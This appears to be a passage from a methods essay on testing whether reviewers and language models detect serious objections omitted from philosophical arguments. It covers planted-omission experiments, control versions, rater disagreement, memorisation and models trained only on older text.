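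The stages of the sequence have an advantage over a panel whose judges all answer the same question, because people doing different tasks might overlook different things. An opponent looks for ways to damage the argument, while a list writer looks for relevant considerations. This advantage probably disappears if one model plays every part, so the reviewer should give the stages to different people and models. She should also remember which failure each check is meant to detect. If a conclusion passes the hedging check, it makes a definite claim, but this is no evidence that the author left nothing out.

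A pass can also be weaker evidence when an argument returns to an earlier stage and is checked again. Suppose an author whose argument has a serious omission makes superficial changes after each flag and resubmits it. If each verdict is independent of the previous ones, she has a 95% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A reader who learns only that the argument eventually passed should still put the chance of an omission at 29%, almost the same as before the review. Verdicts on similar drafts would be less independent than this assumes, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, the reviewer should report every verdict and ask what the author changed after each flag.

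### Existing tests on argumentative writing

No published study appears to have removed a serious objection from philosophical arguments and measured whether reviewers noticed. The nearest work on arguments used naturally occurring omissions. In *Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) took 402 student essays, 251 of which contained no opposing argument, and trained a program to identify which essays lacked one. The program was right 75.6% of the time, while human readers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

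That result is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "no opposing argument" every time would have been right for 62.4% of the essays, and a rule that checked only for "Admittedly" or "argue that" was right for 71.1%. The program relied on similar signals and consistently missed opposing arguments in 29 essays that introduced them without such words. It also couldn't distinguish serious objections from trivial ones, so an essay that answered only one weak objection would count as complete.

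*TYPIC* (2022), a collection of comments on arguments, comes closer to what a philosopher wants from a reviewer, because some of its comments name an objection that the text did not consider, such as the claim that the death penalty helps to brutalise society. These objections are harder to generate automatically because, unlike most of the material in the comments, they could not be copied from the argument.

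Researchers have planted flaws in scientific writing. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) used GPT-4o to introduce a limitation into AI papers, such as comparing too few methods, and checked that the change hadn't caused other problems. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human experts see an original experiment beside a version with a planted flaw and say which is sounder. The researchers then reveal the flaw and ask whether it was fair and consequential. A test for philosophy could use this procedure.

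### Planting omissions in philosophical arguments

The test would start from published arguments that answer a known serious objection:

1. Remove the objection, the reply and every later reference to them, and repair the joins.
2. Make a second altered version by removing a minor objection of similar length instead.
3. Give each reviewer either the intact text or one of the altered versions, and never two versions of the same argument.
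4. Count a detection only when the reviewer names the removed objection.
5. Report detection and false alarms for each check, broken down by the weight of the objection.

The version without the minor objection is a control for reviewers who notice only that a text is short or rarely says "one might object". If a check flags both altered versions equally often, it is probably detecting that something was cut, not that something important is missing.

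Clean removal will be difficult, as it was with medical notes, and there is the added problem that philosophers revise their premises in response to objections. Once an author has added "no self-interested reason" to step 1, the argument already accounts for the parent who refuses the machine for her children's sake, so deleting the discussion of her would leave no serious gap. The researchers would have to restore the earlier premise or drop the example.

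For the same reason, raters should weigh each objection against the altered text. Cooper and colleagues give the example of someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases, which makes an objection about infinite value nearly irrelevant. Their raters took about 5 to 15 minutes over a short position and critique, so three people could each weigh 270 objections to short arguments in about 135 hours in total. Dividing the 270 arguments equally into three bands of weight would put 90 in each, enough to estimate a detection rate near 37% to within about 10 percentage points per band. The 270 intact versions would be enough to estimate a false alarm rate near 6% to within 3 points.

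The researchers should run every check on the same texts and publish the results together. They could then count how often all the checks miss the same objection, instead of guessing from other tasks how correlated the misses are.

Published arguments aren't complete, so some apparent false alarms will be correct. When a reviewer says that an intact text omits an objection, other raters should judge how serious the objection is without knowing which version she read. If they find it serious, she has found a real omission, and the researchers shouldn't count it as a false alarm.

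Raters will also disagree about which objections are serious. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a critic objects that a voting system still forces people to think strategically. Four raters' scores imply weights from 0.21 to 0.34 for this objection, so a boundary at 0.25 would put it in different bands depending on the rater. The researchers could report disputed objections separately. A check that works only on objections everybody considers serious would still be useful, but readers should be told about that restriction.

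A model may also remember the original paper. If it recognises a famous argument, it can recall the objection without noticing that anything is missing, so its score won't predict how well it does on a new argument. Paraphrasing helps only a little, because the model may still recognise the ideas. The researchers should prefer papers that appeared after the model's training data ends, and compare its results on these and older papers. Human specialists may remember the originals too, so the researchers should ask them whether they recognised each text.

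Every planted omission is already known to somebody, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. The omitted objections are also ones that an author thought she could answer, since she published a reply. Real omissions include objections that authors avoided because they had no answer, and objections that nobody had thought of. A check could do well on planted omissions and still miss most of these.

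### Arguments older than their decisive objection

A second test could use arguments written before anyone had raised a decisive objection to them. For example, researchers could give reviewers an account of knowledge as justified true belief and see whether anyone came up with a case like Gettier's. But philosophers today already know Gettier's cases, and current models have been trained on text about them. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a model to behave as if it had been trained earlier doesn't reliably remove what it has learned since.

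Some models were trained only on text from before the later work. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, was trained only on English text published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including Ranke-4B, a set of models whose training text stops at dates from 1913 to 1946. Even the latest of these dates is before both Gettier's paper and Russell's stopped clock. The same list includes ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers could compare versions from just before and just after an objection appeared.

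The researchers would need to check that the training data contained no later text, perhaps from a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events were under its model, and found that they were more improbable for events after the model's cutoff. This is good evidence that the model hadn't been trained on text about later wars and inventions, but less direct evidence that it hadn't been trained on a later objection in epistemology.

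These models are small, so a failure could mean only that the model reasons poorly. To check this, the researchers could also plant omissions in arguments from the model's own period, using objections already published by then. Suppose a model finds 30% of those objections and 3% of the ones that came later. The planted test would then overstate that model's ability to find new objections by a factor of ten. The researchers would also need arguments from the period to which philosophers still know of no decisive objection, to see how often the model claims to have found one. Scorers who know Gettier's case might read it into a vague answer, so they should require an actual counterexample.

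Researchers could also run a version of this test on people by collecting new arguments now, recording what each check flags, and looking ten years later at which serious objections philosophers have raised since. Those would be objections that the reviewers could not have remembered and the experimenters had not chosen.
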